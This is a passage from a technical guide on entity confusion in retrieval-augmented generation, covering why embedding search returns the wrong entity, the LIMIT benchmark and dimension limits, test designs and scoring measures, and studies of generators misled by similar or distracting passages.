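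Manchanda and Shivaswamy regard this sensitivity to names as a bias because they want to compare plots. It would help in a search for facts about Alejandro. But plot summaries tend to repeat characters' names, and "Alejandro" and "Jelani" probably occur in more distinct contexts than atorvastatin and simvastatin.

Rare names have a further disadvantage. The word "sodium" appears in a vast number of sentences in a language model's training data, but a small solar installer's name may appear only a few times or never. The model also breaks unfamiliar names into fragments that occur in many other names. The resulting vector may represent the type of company better than the company itself. Citing earlier work, *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) notes that dense retrievers can perform poorly on questions about entities, especially less common ones, and that outside knowledge about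 rarer entities can help. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) uses the term "blind spots" for entities that off-the-shelf retrievers have trouble finding and shows that a simple classifier can predict them.

### A worked example

The right passage can lose even when it is the only one with the right name. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that in every vector, 90% of the squared length represents the topic and 10% represents the name. If these two parts are at right angles, the cosine between question and passage is

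cos = 0.9 × topic match + 0.1 × name match

where each match is itself a cosine. The question asks for sodium's melting point. The collection has a short list of potassium's physical properties, which matches the topic perfectly, and a passage that mentions sodium's melting point between remarks on its history and uses.

| Passage | Topic match | Name match | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
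| Potassium's properties | 1.00 | 0 | 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.900 |
| Sodium's history, uses and melting point | 0.85 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.865 |

The margin is −0.035, so the potassium passage ranks first. For the sodium passage to win, its topic match would have to exceed 0.89.

That calculation assumes that the two names have nothing in common. If their vectors have a cosine of 0.7, the potassium passage scores 0.97, and the sodium passage needs a topic match above 0.967 to beat it. Giving the name more weight helps the sodium passage. If the name accounts for 30% of the squared length and the name match is 0 again, the potassium passage scores 0.70 and the sodium passage scores 0.895.

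The two experiments with altered texts suggest shares on either side of 10%. If the replacement names in Manchanda and Shivaswamy's summaries had nothing in common with the originals, cosines of 0.68 to 0.89 would mean that names made up 11% to 32% of the squared length. By the same reasoning, the details that distinguish Zahn and Chana's near-identical documents made up only 2.3%. The right share therefore depends on the text and the model.

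### Embedding dimension and the LIMIT benchmark

Another possible explanation is that the vectors have too few numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a theorem that links the dimension of an embedding, which is how many numbers it has, to the sets of documents that a search can return. Take *n* documents and suppose that for every possible set of *k* of them, some question vector puts exactly that set at the top. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring document in the set always beats the best document outside it by at least 2γ, and that all vectors have length 1. The dimension *d* must then satisfy

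d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of *k* documents.

The proof limits the number of sets by limiting how many question vectors can fit in the space. Two different sets each contain a document that the other lacks. Each set's question vector must give that set's document a score 2γ higher than the other's, so the two question vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many sets.

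For a million documents and a required gap of γ = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair, 52 for every set of ten and 3,296 for every set of a thousand. These minimums depend on the gap. Bangachev and colleagues show that if any positive gap is acceptable, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to return every set of *k* documents, however many documents there are, but the gap may be far too small to use. For the largest achievable gap, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to *k* × log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of documents.

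Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT benchmark to test real models on many combinations of relevant documents. Its 50,000 documents list things that invented people like, and its 1,000 queries take the form "who likes X?" Each query has exactly two relevant documents, both from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that group.

The task is trivial for a human reader, but embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their first 100 results. When the collection held only the 46 relevant documents, the best model still found less than 60% of the right documents in its first two results. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full benchmark because the queries and documents use the same words. When the researchers replaced the liked items in the 46-document version with synonyms, BM25's score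 fell by more than 89%, to below that of most embedding models. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received them and the 46 documents in one prompt.

Dimension alone does not account for these failures. When Weller and colleagues let a program adjust the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough to represent every pair of the 46 documents. Training a model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents that appeared in its first ten results from almost zero to only 2.8%, so unfamiliar wording was not the main problem either.

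Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether better question vectors could improve retrieval. For 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the known right answers to search for the best vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The question vectors produced by embedding models rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often retrieved less than 25%. After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered the training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new questions, although it had seen all 46 documents during training. A model that keeps one vector per token found 99.8%. Other training methods might do better, but the document vectors evidently contained the necessary distinctions, and the models failed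 to produce question vectors that used them.

The theorem does not explain why a search for sodium returns potassium. It depends on the number of possible combinations of documents, not on their wording, so it would apply equally to a collection in which no two documents were alike. A question about one entity often needs only one passage to be ranked first. In that case (k = 1), with γ = 0.1, the theorem requires only six dimensions for a million documents and nine for a billion, while common embedding models have 384 to 4,096. The theorem also cannot predict which kinds of combination a model will miss, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge. It is more relevant to questions that need a particular combination of passages, such as a comparison of several elements. *With Argus Eyes* links the blind spots it reports to such limits of dimension, but Wikum and colleagues' results make training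 a more likely cause.

A larger embedding may still help somewhat with rare names. Killingback and colleagues trained models with embeddings of 32 to more than 28,000 dimensions. In their older family of models, performance improved sharply up to 256 dimensions and hardly at all beyond 1,024. They suggest that the extra dimensions mainly represent infrequent features of text, which would include unusual names. But their main measure could hardly detect this benefit, because it compared each correct passage with 256 random ones, which would seldom include one about a similar entity.

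## Testing whether retrieval returns the right entity

A margin compares a handful of passages, but a live search ranks every passage in the collection. A developer can measure how often a wrong-entity passage comes first by running the search on questions whose right passages are known and checking the top results.

### Building the test

The first step is to collect pairs of confusable entities. Sorting the names in the collection by spelling brings together those that are identical or differ by a letter. The developer can find entities with similar descriptions by using each passage's vector to look up the most similar passage from another document. Pairs found this way are hardest for the embedding model that produced the vectors, so a fair comparison of several models needs pairs from another source, such as the list of names.

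Random wrong passages make the test too easy. *HELEA* (2026) examines two standard test sets for matching entries between databases, in which 81.71% and 99.92% of the matching entries have identical names. Randomly chosen wrong entries rarely share a name, so a program that only looks up names gets a misleadingly high score. Passages about the right entity that don't answer the question are a useful control. *Embedding Subspace Partitioning for Dynamic Multi-Objective Retrieval* (2026) pairs a question about Martin Luther King's speeches with a passage about his birthday. A search that matches only names would do well on confusable pairs but fail here.

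Each question must contain enough information to identify one entity. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) requires this of its AmbER sets, which are groups of questions about entities that share a name. "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" is acceptable because only one Abe Lincoln in the data fought in a war. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" is not, because it could be about any of them, so no ranking could be counted as wrong. A question about a contract has to name the party and sometimes the date.

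The test needs questions about both entities in a pair. A search that returns the president's article for the question about the battle may simply favour the most famous Lincoln. The developer should therefore also ask which instrument Abe Lincoln plays, because the right article for that question is about a trombonist.

A language model can write the test questions. For their telecommunications benchmark, Gajjar and Shah had one model write a question from each passage and a second model reject questions that were vague or that the passage did not answer. This produced 9,000 question-passage pairs. For confusable entities, the second model should also read the other entity's passage and reject any question that passage answers equally well.

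Before running the questions, the developer labels each passage with the entity it describes. The label should come from the document's metadata, such as a file name or company number, because the passage may not name the entity. The developer then runs every question through dense, keyword and combined search over the same passages. The index should hold the full collection, since a small sample leaves out most of the passages that could be retrieved by mistake.

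### Scoring the results

Suppose there are *N* questions. For each one, *r* is the rank of the right passage and *w* is the rank of the best wrong-entity passage. Five measures are useful:

top-k accuracy = (questions with r ≤ k) / N

mean reciprocal rank = (sum of 1/r over all questions) / N

entity confusion = (questions with w < r) / N

wrong-entity share at k = (wrong-entity passages in the first k results, over all questions) / (k × N)

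pairs resolved = (pairs with r < w for both questions) / (number of pairs)

Mean reciprocal rank is the average score across questions, where a question scores 1 point if the right passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. Gajjar and Shah give no points if the passage ranks below fifth. For a dense retriever, the AmbER study's entity confusion measure equals the share of questions with a negative margin.

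Here are invented results for two pairs and the first five passages.

| Entity in the question | Rank of right passage | Rank of best wrong-entity passage | Wrong-entity passages in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Potassium | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Atorvastatin | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simvastatin | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Top-1 accuracy is 2/4, or 50%, and top-5 accuracy is 100%. The mean reciprocal rank is (1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 0.71. Entity confusion is only 25%, because in one of the two top-1 failures the first two passages were about the right drug, atorvastatin, but did not answer the question. One of the two pairs is resolved. The wrong-entity share is 35%, which means that 7 of the 20 passages the generator receives are about something else, even though top-5 accuracy is 100%.

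The wrong-entity share cannot always reach zero. If a lease is split into only three passages and the search returns five, at least two must come from other documents. Comparisons should therefore use the same *k* (the number of passages returned), and *k* = 1 is the easiest to interpret.

Small tests give only rough estimates of how often retrieval confuses entities. With 100 independent questions and an entity confusion rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 8 percentage points. With 20 questions, it is about 18 points.

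### Famous and obscure names

The AmbER sets cover 2,093 names shared by people and 5,237 shared by other things, such as Apple the company and Apple the band. Chen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and used page views to decide which entity with each name was the most famous. The table gives their results for questions about people. TF-IDF is a keyword method similar to BM25, DPR is a dense retriever from 2020, and Bootleg is an entity linker, a program that identifies which known entity a name refers to.

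| Search method | Right article first, famous person | Right article first, obscure person | Entity confusion, famous person | Entity confusion, obscure person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

All three methods did worse on questions about the obscure people. On these questions, DPR and Bootleg had almost the same entity confusion, but Bootleg put the right article first more than seven times as often. DPR mostly returned articles that weren't about anyone with the name in the question, so a test should report accuracy and confusion together.

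Keyword search confused entities most often because it can't use a shared name to tell them apart. It has to rely on the question's other words, and an article about a trombonist may never use the word "instrument". Chen and colleagues suggest that retrieval also favors famous people because their articles are longer and may contain the question's words more often.

Seven people tried about 120 of the questions, choosing each time from three articles about entities with the same name. They picked the right article for every question about a person and for 97.9% of the others, so the questions themselves were not the cause of the retrieval errors. On the same task, DPR chose correctly for 69.1% of the questions about people and 68.3% of the others, while guessing would give 33%.

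Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, tested the more basic ability to find an entity by its name. Their EntityQuestions dataset has 24 types of question, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", with up to 1,000 facts for each. DPR had beaten BM25 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with top-20 accuracy of 80.1% to 64.4%. On EntityQuestions, the same DPR model scored 49.7% and BM25 scored 72.0%. A version of DPR trained on four datasets scored 56.7%. The gap was largest for questions about people. On questions about where someone was born, BM25 found the answer 75.3% of the time and the first version of DPR found it 25.4% of the time.

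DPR did well on the most common entities, but its accuracy fell quickly as they became rarer. Unfamiliar names were only part of the problem, because further training on birthplace questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 25.4% to 73.9%, even though the training and test names shared no tokens. Updating only the model that embeds passages gave 72.8%, while updating only the one that embeds questions gave 45.4%. Before the training, the vectors of passages about birthplaces lay close together. The gains did not carry over well to other types of question, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 62.8%.

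Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) later repeated the comparison in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* and reported a top-20 accuracy of 56.6% for DPR, 70.8% for BM25 and 73.3% for the two combined. They averaged over all questions instead of over question types, which may explain the small differences from the original figures.

Newer embedding models have closed most of this gap. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports the following top-20 accuracies for searches of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

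| Search method | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.2% | 59.1% |
| DPR | 56.8% | 79.3% |
| gte-base | 70.8% | 77.0% |
| bge-base | 71.0% | 82.3% |
| e5-base | 72.4% | 86.2% |

The last three models date from 2022 to 2024. They are about as good as keyword search on simple questions about entities and far better on ordinary search queries, so DPR's 2021 results no longer describe dense retrieval in general. The comparison doesn't include the latest embedding models, which are based on large language models. Every method in the table still fails on more than a quarter of the questions.

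EntityQuestions is a limited test of whether a retriever confuses similar entities. It counts a question as a success if any of the first 20 passages contains the answer. If the question asks where someone was born and the answer is London, a passage about another person born there can count. The score also doesn't show whether the other 19 passages are about the right person.

### Contracts, company filings and technical standards

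Non-disclosure agreements, like leases, often follow one template. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often dense search takes text from the wrong legal document. Their measure, document-level retrieval mismatch, is

mismatch at k = (passages in the first k results that come from a wrong document) / k

When every document in a collection is about a different entity, this figure equals the wrong-entity share. In other collections it is higher, because it also counts passages about the right entity that come from other documents.

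Researchers cut 362 non-disclosure agreements into 500-character passages, and over 95% of the passages their search retrieved came from the wrong agreement. Picking passages at random from agreements of equal length would give 99.7%, so the search was little better than chance at finding the right agreement. Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, because the researchers retrieved up to 64 passages per question and a short agreement has fewer than 64. But they found low retrieval scores with several embedding models and search designs.

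In one example, the user asks whether Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement lets the recipient independently develop information similar to what it received. The search returned a passage from ROI Corporation's agreement that contained only the heading "NON-DISCLOSURE AGREEMENT FOR PROSPECTIVE PURCHASERS". The heading matches the type of document in the question, but not the company or the topic.

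*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) describes a similar failure in company filings. The collection held 508,714 passages from the risk sections of 5,210 companies' annual reports to the US financial regulator. Five questions each asked what a named company had disclosed about one topic, which should suit dense search because the answer is in a single document. Amin ran each question three times, and only 3 of the 15 attempts passed, all on the same question.

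When asked about Moderna's manufacturing and supply-chain risks, the system retrieved eight passages about supply-chain risk, but they came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA. The same question had passed when the collection held only one month of filings. A larger collection has more companies that can outrank Moderna. If 0.2% of other companies have a passage that scores higher than Moderna's best one, that is about ten companies in a collection of 5,210, enough to push Moderna out of the first eight results. In a collection a tenth of that size, it is about one.

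The 12 failed attempts may not have been wrong-entity answers. Amin's scoring program labelled them "uncited" because they contained the required company name and at least one topic word but no correct citation. The program could detect a false statement only if the answer named a forbidden company or cited a wrong filing, so an uncited answer that presented NVIDIA's risks as Moderna's could have received the same label as a correct answer from the model's memory. Amin reports no false statements from this system, but the scoring could not have ruled them out.

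The setup also made retrieval harder than it needed to be. Amin used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that processes only about the first 1,000 characters of a passage. The passages were 1,400 characters long, so the embeddings left out the end of many of them. There were only five questions of this type, and Amin wrote them while developing a competing system. A stronger embedding model might do better, though Amin expects restricting the search to the right company's filings would help more.

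For technical standards, the best evidence is less direct. Gajjar and Shah tested eight embedding models on telecommunications documents, including the specifications with the two registration procedures that share steps 5 to 7. A search counted as correct only if the top result was the passage from which the question was written. Most of the models were right less than half the time. The best, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, reached 62.5% on one set of specifications and 61.9% on another. Gajjar and Shah did not record which passage came first when a search failed. It may have been a neighbouring procedure, an unrelated passage or another passage that answered the question just as well, so the best model put a passage about the wrong entity first in at most about 38% of searches.

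Their experiment is also a reason to test with the live system's exact settings. Adding a telecommunications-specific instruction to each question lowered Qwen3's accuracy on one set of specifications from 61.0% to 54.1% but raised it on program code from 48.9% to 56.1%.

### Where keyword search fails as well

A keyword search for "Evelozcity" will find the agreement's opening paragraph, which contains the name. It may not find the clause that answers the question, because that clause refers only to "the Recipient" and other companies' agreements may contain the same wording.

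Reuter and colleagues tested combined dense and BM25 search after adding a short document summary, often naming the parties, to every passage. Across four types of legal document, dense search alone had an average mismatch of 19.3% and retrieved 41.8% of the correct text. Giving BM25 half the weight changed these figures to 18.5% and 41.5%. Giving it three quarters reduced the mismatch to 18.2%, but also reduced the correct text retrieved to 36.6%. The researchers' explanation is that the summaries contain names that a keyword search can match, while the clauses use ordinary language. Every passage of an agreement has the same summary, so a matching name helps to find the agreement but not the clause.

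Sometimes the name is missing from the whole document. Of the 151 subsidiaries Amin checked, only one appeared by name in the risk section of its parent company's report. No search method can match a question about the risks of one of the other 150 to that section by name. The system first has to look up the subsidiary's parent company in a separate list.

Exact matching can also cause errors when people share a surname. In one system Amin studied, a language model wrote database queries that looked people up by name. When asked about Monica Lozano, the system listed companies including Mondelez and Ternium, where the Lozanos with roles are Mariano and Santiago. Amin counted six false statements in 180 attempts with three systems, and all six occurred because this system confused people with the same surname.

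Comparing keyword and dense search on each question helps find the cause of a retrieval error. If keyword search ranks the right passage first and dense search does not, the embedding is probably giving the name too little weight. If both fail, the developer should check whether the passage contains the name and whether another entity shares it.

### Well-known facts can inflate the score

A retriever may find the right passage because it contains a familiar answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* tested eight dense retrievers on pairs of sentences about the same subject. For a question about the citizenship of a man called Mukul Roy, one sentence gave India and the other gave Bulgaria. Both sentences match the question equally well in every other respect, so a retriever that used only the question's wording would have no basis for ranking one above the other.

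Every retriever usually ranked the sentence higher if it contained the answer that was more probable under the retriever's underlying language model. The share of pairs in which this happened ranged from 62.5% for DPR to 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In a second experiment, the expected answer appeared in a sentence about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India." These irrelevant sentences ranked above the relevant ones, such as the one about Bulgarian citizenship, in 36.6% of pairs with DPR and 65.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

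The researchers used short artificial sentences and selected questions for which the language model already favoured the expected answer, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary searches. But they also found a preference for familiar answers in all the retrievers they tested on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers.

Both sentences in each pair were about the right person, so the experiments did not measure confusion between entities. But they suggest that a test based on famous facts could overstate retrieval accuracy. A search might rank the sodium page first partly because it contains a familiar melting point, whereas the notice period in a private lease would not be familiar. Developers can check for this by swapping the melting points on the sodium and potassium pages, embedding the pages again and repeating the questions. The sodium page is still the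 right result for a question about sodium, so if it drops in the ranking, the search was relying partly on the expected figure.

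## Testing whether the model keeps entities apart in the text it reads

Even when a search ranks the sodium page first, it often passes the potassium page to the generator too. The generator then has to take the melting point from the sodium page, not the potassium page. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this can fail. They have demonstrated some inside working models and inferred others from related experiments.

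### Why the right passage may not be enough

To answer from a text about several things, a language model has to link each attribute to the entity it belongs to, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a mechanism for it. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. In their account, the activations for an entity encode both the entity and an abstract tag, the binding ID. The activations for its attribute encode the attribute and the same tag. For the text "Sodium melts at 97.8 °C. Potassium melts at 63.7 °C", the model would hold two tagged pairs:

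sodium (ID 0) and 97.8 (ID 0)

potassium (ID 1) and 63.7 (ID 1)

When the question mentions sodium, the model selects the attribute that has sodium's ID. One piece of evidence is that the model keeps the original pairs when the activations of two attributes are swapped. If it found attributes by their place in the text, the swap would give each entity the other's attribute.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later examined these tags using short texts about boxes and their contents, or people and what they sell. It found that one part of the activations mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear. This part affects which attribute the model links to which entity, so the tag seems to work partly like a running number. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on texts with 3 to 20 groups of entities. As the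 number of groups increased, the model became worse at using position to bind the groups in the middle. It has other ways of finding the right attribute, so this weakness need not produce a wrong answer.

All three papers used short, artificial texts, so we can only infer that binding also fails between two retrieved pages, or that it fails more often when the entities are alike. The inference is plausible because twenty passages from similar company filings could contain far more than twenty pairs.

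Simpler reading programs do make this kind of error. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) analysed the mistakes of ELECTRA-small, a program that answers by copying words from a paragraph. Each paragraph contained the right answer and an added sentence designed to mislead, so retrieval could not have caused the errors. In 625 of 2,089 errors (29.9%), the program picked the wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong city, year or team. However, this category would also include a wrong year for the right event, and ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than even a small generator today.

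A citation is weak evidence that the model checked which entity a passage describes. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, decides whether to add one. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant passage such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied selected activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference for starting a citation, as opposed to ending the sentence, moved:

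score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" is the preference with the relevant passage, "corrupted" is the preference with the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the preference after the copying. If these are 4, −2 and 1, the score is 3/6, so the copied activations account for half the difference.

Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the model's tendency to cite, even though the question was identical in both runs. An early layer adds information to the model's representation of the name where it first appears in the passage, and the model carries this information to the same name in the question. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore cite a passage because the names match, whether or not it took the answer from there.

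This experiment tested only when one small model cites, not which facts it states. If other models rely on the same shortcut, a passage about the wrong Michael Jordan would pass the check as easily as a passage about the right one. This is an inference, since van Dort and Heuss did not test entities with the same name.

What a model learned in training can also interfere with how it reads a text. The model that wrote 1620 for the Battle of White Mountain, when its input gave 2013, replaced the date in the text with one it had learned. Models may also favour the better-known of two entities with the same name, but this is less certain. Lee and colleagues suggested such a bias to explain why two larger models did worse than smaller ones on *AmbigDocs*, but did not test it.

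Direct evidence is also missing for passages that leave out their subject. No model could tell from "Its melting point is 63.7 C" alone that the figure is potassium's, but we don't know how often models fail when the name appears elsewhere in the prompt.

A model could still avoid most of these errors by replying that the passages do not answer the question. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined why models often answer anyway. The researchers gave six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with "Insufficient information" as an option. Some prompts contained only a true statement about the wrong entity, date or place. In a separate task with 200 of the questions, the researchers asked each model whether that statement applied to the question. The models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches, although every statement named its subject, date or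 place.

Failing to notice the mismatch is only part of the explanation. The researchers also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage, and for which it had judged the misleading statement inapplicable. When that statement was the only text in the prompt, the models still chose its answer 20.3% of the time. A general tendency to use whatever text is present would explain this. But the models judged the statement and answered the question in separate requests, so a model that recognised the mismatch in one may have missed it in the other.

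### The four-condition test

A developer can test a system for these problems by asking the same question several times and changing only the passages. This bypasses the search, so every error comes from the generator or the way the passages are written.

| Passages in the prompt | Correct response | What potassium's value in the answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium page | Sodium's melting point | The value came from memory or is a coincidence |
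| Sodium page and potassium page | Sodium's melting point | The model took the value from the wrong page |
| Potassium page | The passages do not give it | The model accepted a page about another element |
| Page on an unrelated subject | The passages do not give it | The value came from memory or is a coincidence |

When both pages are present, each should come first half the time, because the order can affect the answer. A useful further run pairs the sodium page with the unrelated page, which should be as long as the potassium page. If accuracy falls as much with the unrelated page as with the potassium page, the cause is the extra text and not the similar entity.

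The developer should also ask each question with no passages. When Wang and colleagues did this, the models chose the answer that was true of the wrong entity, date or place 22.6% of the time. A wrong-entity answer in the other conditions may therefore have nothing to do with the passage.

Sodium's real melting point is a poor choice for the test because the model probably remembers it. The developer can replace the real figures with invented ones, such as 71.2 °C on the sodium page and 88.5 °C on the potassium page. If the model is asked about sodium, an answer of 88.5 °C then almost certainly comes from the potassium page, and an answer of 97.8 °C, the real value, comes from memory. Private facts, such as the notice periods in two leases, also work and need no editing.

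The passages should look exactly as they do in the live system, even where names are missing. Repeating the test with the document's title added to each passage measures how much the missing names contribute to the errors. If wrong-entity answers then become rare, the way the documents were split was a large part of the problem.

Each answer falls into one of four classes: correct, the neighbour's value, another wrong value, or no answer. All four shares belong in the results, since a model that refuses every question would have no wrong-entity answers. For the condition with both pages, the most informative figure covers only questions that the model can answer from the right page:

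confusion rate = (questions answered correctly with the right page alone but with the neighbour's value when both are present) / (questions answered correctly with the right page alone)

Suppose the model answers 190 of 200 questions correctly when it has only the right page. When it also has the neighbour's page, it gives the neighbour's value for 8 of those 190 questions. The confusion rate is 8/190, or 4.2%.

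Detecting errors this rare requires a large test. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a model that makes no errors on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of 3%.

### Two tests from 2024

*AmbigDocs* tests models on prompts that contain passages about several entities with the same name. Its 36,098 questions cover 102,624 entities and have an average of 2.9 correct answers each. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so a good answer lists every entity with its own attribute. Lee and colleagues tested the models with and without two worked examples in the prompt and sorted the models' answers into five types.

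| Type of answer | Example: where Judge Day was born | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All three judges by full name, each with the right state | 38.9% | 58.6% | 32.8% | 43.5% |
| Partial | Two of the judges by full name, each with the right state | 25.0% | 24.0% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio" | 12.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
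| Merged | Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio | 21.0% | 12.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| No answer | The passages do not say | 3.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Merged answers are the most harmful because they turn several entities into one. Asked for the dates Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B gave one man two terms a century apart, in 1829–1838 and 1929–1930. The earlier term belonged to Felix Grundy and the later one to Joseph R. Grundy. Three of the other four models gave only Felix Grundy's dates, and two of those three did not identify which Grundy the dates belonged to.

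The models had little trouble with one passage at a time. GPT-4's answers contained 85.5% of the words of the correct answer when it had a single passage, but 63.2% of the words of all the correct answers when it had several. Part of that drop comes from leaving entities out rather than confusing them. Lee and colleagues read 600 answers and found none that swapped attributes between two entities. The more common failure was stating a fact without saying which entity it described. Every passage in their prompts began with its entity's full name, which may have prevented swaps.

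These results are outdated, since all five models date from 2023 or earlier. The test is close to the problem of confusable entities because its entities are distinct, but its task differs from the usual one, where a person who asks about sodium wants one answer rather than a list of everything that could match the question.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, varied how closely a misleading passage was related to the question. One question was "In what city was Julius Erving born?" Erving, a basketball player, was born in New York. The researchers first recorded each model's answer from memory and then gave it one of three kinds of text:

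- an unrelated passage about C. J. Bonaparte, who lived in Baltimore
- a partly related text, with one paragraph about Erving that omits his birthplace and another about Baltimore
- a related text that connects Erving with Baltimore, for example by comparing him with Bonaparte, "who was born in Baltimore"

None of these texts gives Erving's birthplace. The table shows how often each model switched to the misleading answer on PopQA, a set of questions about entities. Each model could choose its own earlier answer, the misleading one or "I'm not sure".

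| Model | Unrelated | Partly related | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% |

The passage that Wu and colleagues call unrelated gives the same type of fact about a different person, so it is a wrong-entity passage. Three of the four models were rarely misled by it, presumably because "Bonaparte" looks nothing like "Erving". They made about two to four times as many errors when the text mentioned both men or linked Erving to Baltimore. This suggests that passages comparing entities, such as a table of alkali metals or a news story about two rival companies, are especially risky. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the related texts for the experiment and made up some of the connections, so real passages may be less misleading.

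The models gave the misleading answer far less often when the prompt also included their own earlier account of the correct facts. With one related text, adding this account reduced the rate from 22.5% to 1.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 83.5% to 11.8% for Llama 2 7B. With three related texts and the account, the rates were 5.5% and 42.4%.

With three related texts and the model's earlier account, both models made the error less often when they answered in their own words than on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 5.5% to 2.7%, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 42.4% to 14.1%. Multiple-choice tests may thus overstate how often a system that writes free text makes the error.

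### Why better search returns more distracting passages

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a single passage misleads a model. They instructed the model to answer only from the passage and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if it did not contain the answer. For a question *q* and a passage *p* that does not answer it, the distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

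If the model has a 0.2 probability of abstaining, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.8. The measure corresponds to the third and fourth rows of the four-condition test, but it counts any answer, including a correct one from memory. The researchers therefore used it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They then ran searches over Wikipedia, removed every passage that contained or implied the right answer, and measured how distracting the rest were. Passages that ranked higher were more distracting. Passages from a standard search misled the model more than those from a search the researchers had steered away from the answer. Adding a reranker made the passages in the top five positions even more distracting.

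Selection explains this. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 irrelevant passages contain something that looks like an answer. A random sample would seldom include one of them, but a good search ranks them at the top because they match the question so well. The reranker then removes the less convincing ones. The passages that remain have the features that also lead a generator to treat them as answers. A better search is still not worse overall, because it also finds the right passage more often, and these averages exclude the right passages.

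Amiraz and colleagues measured how much harm such passages do when the model also receives the right one. They paired the right passage with either a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8), and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. On Natural Questions, a weak distractor lowered the accuracy of seven models by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. Model size gave only limited protection. With a hard distractor, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80.6% to 73.9%.

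Most of these distractors are not about a confusable entity. In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the distractor mentions a common but mistaken belief that the film was *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that answer even though the right passage was in the prompt. The distractor is about the right song, so this is not a wrong-entity answer.

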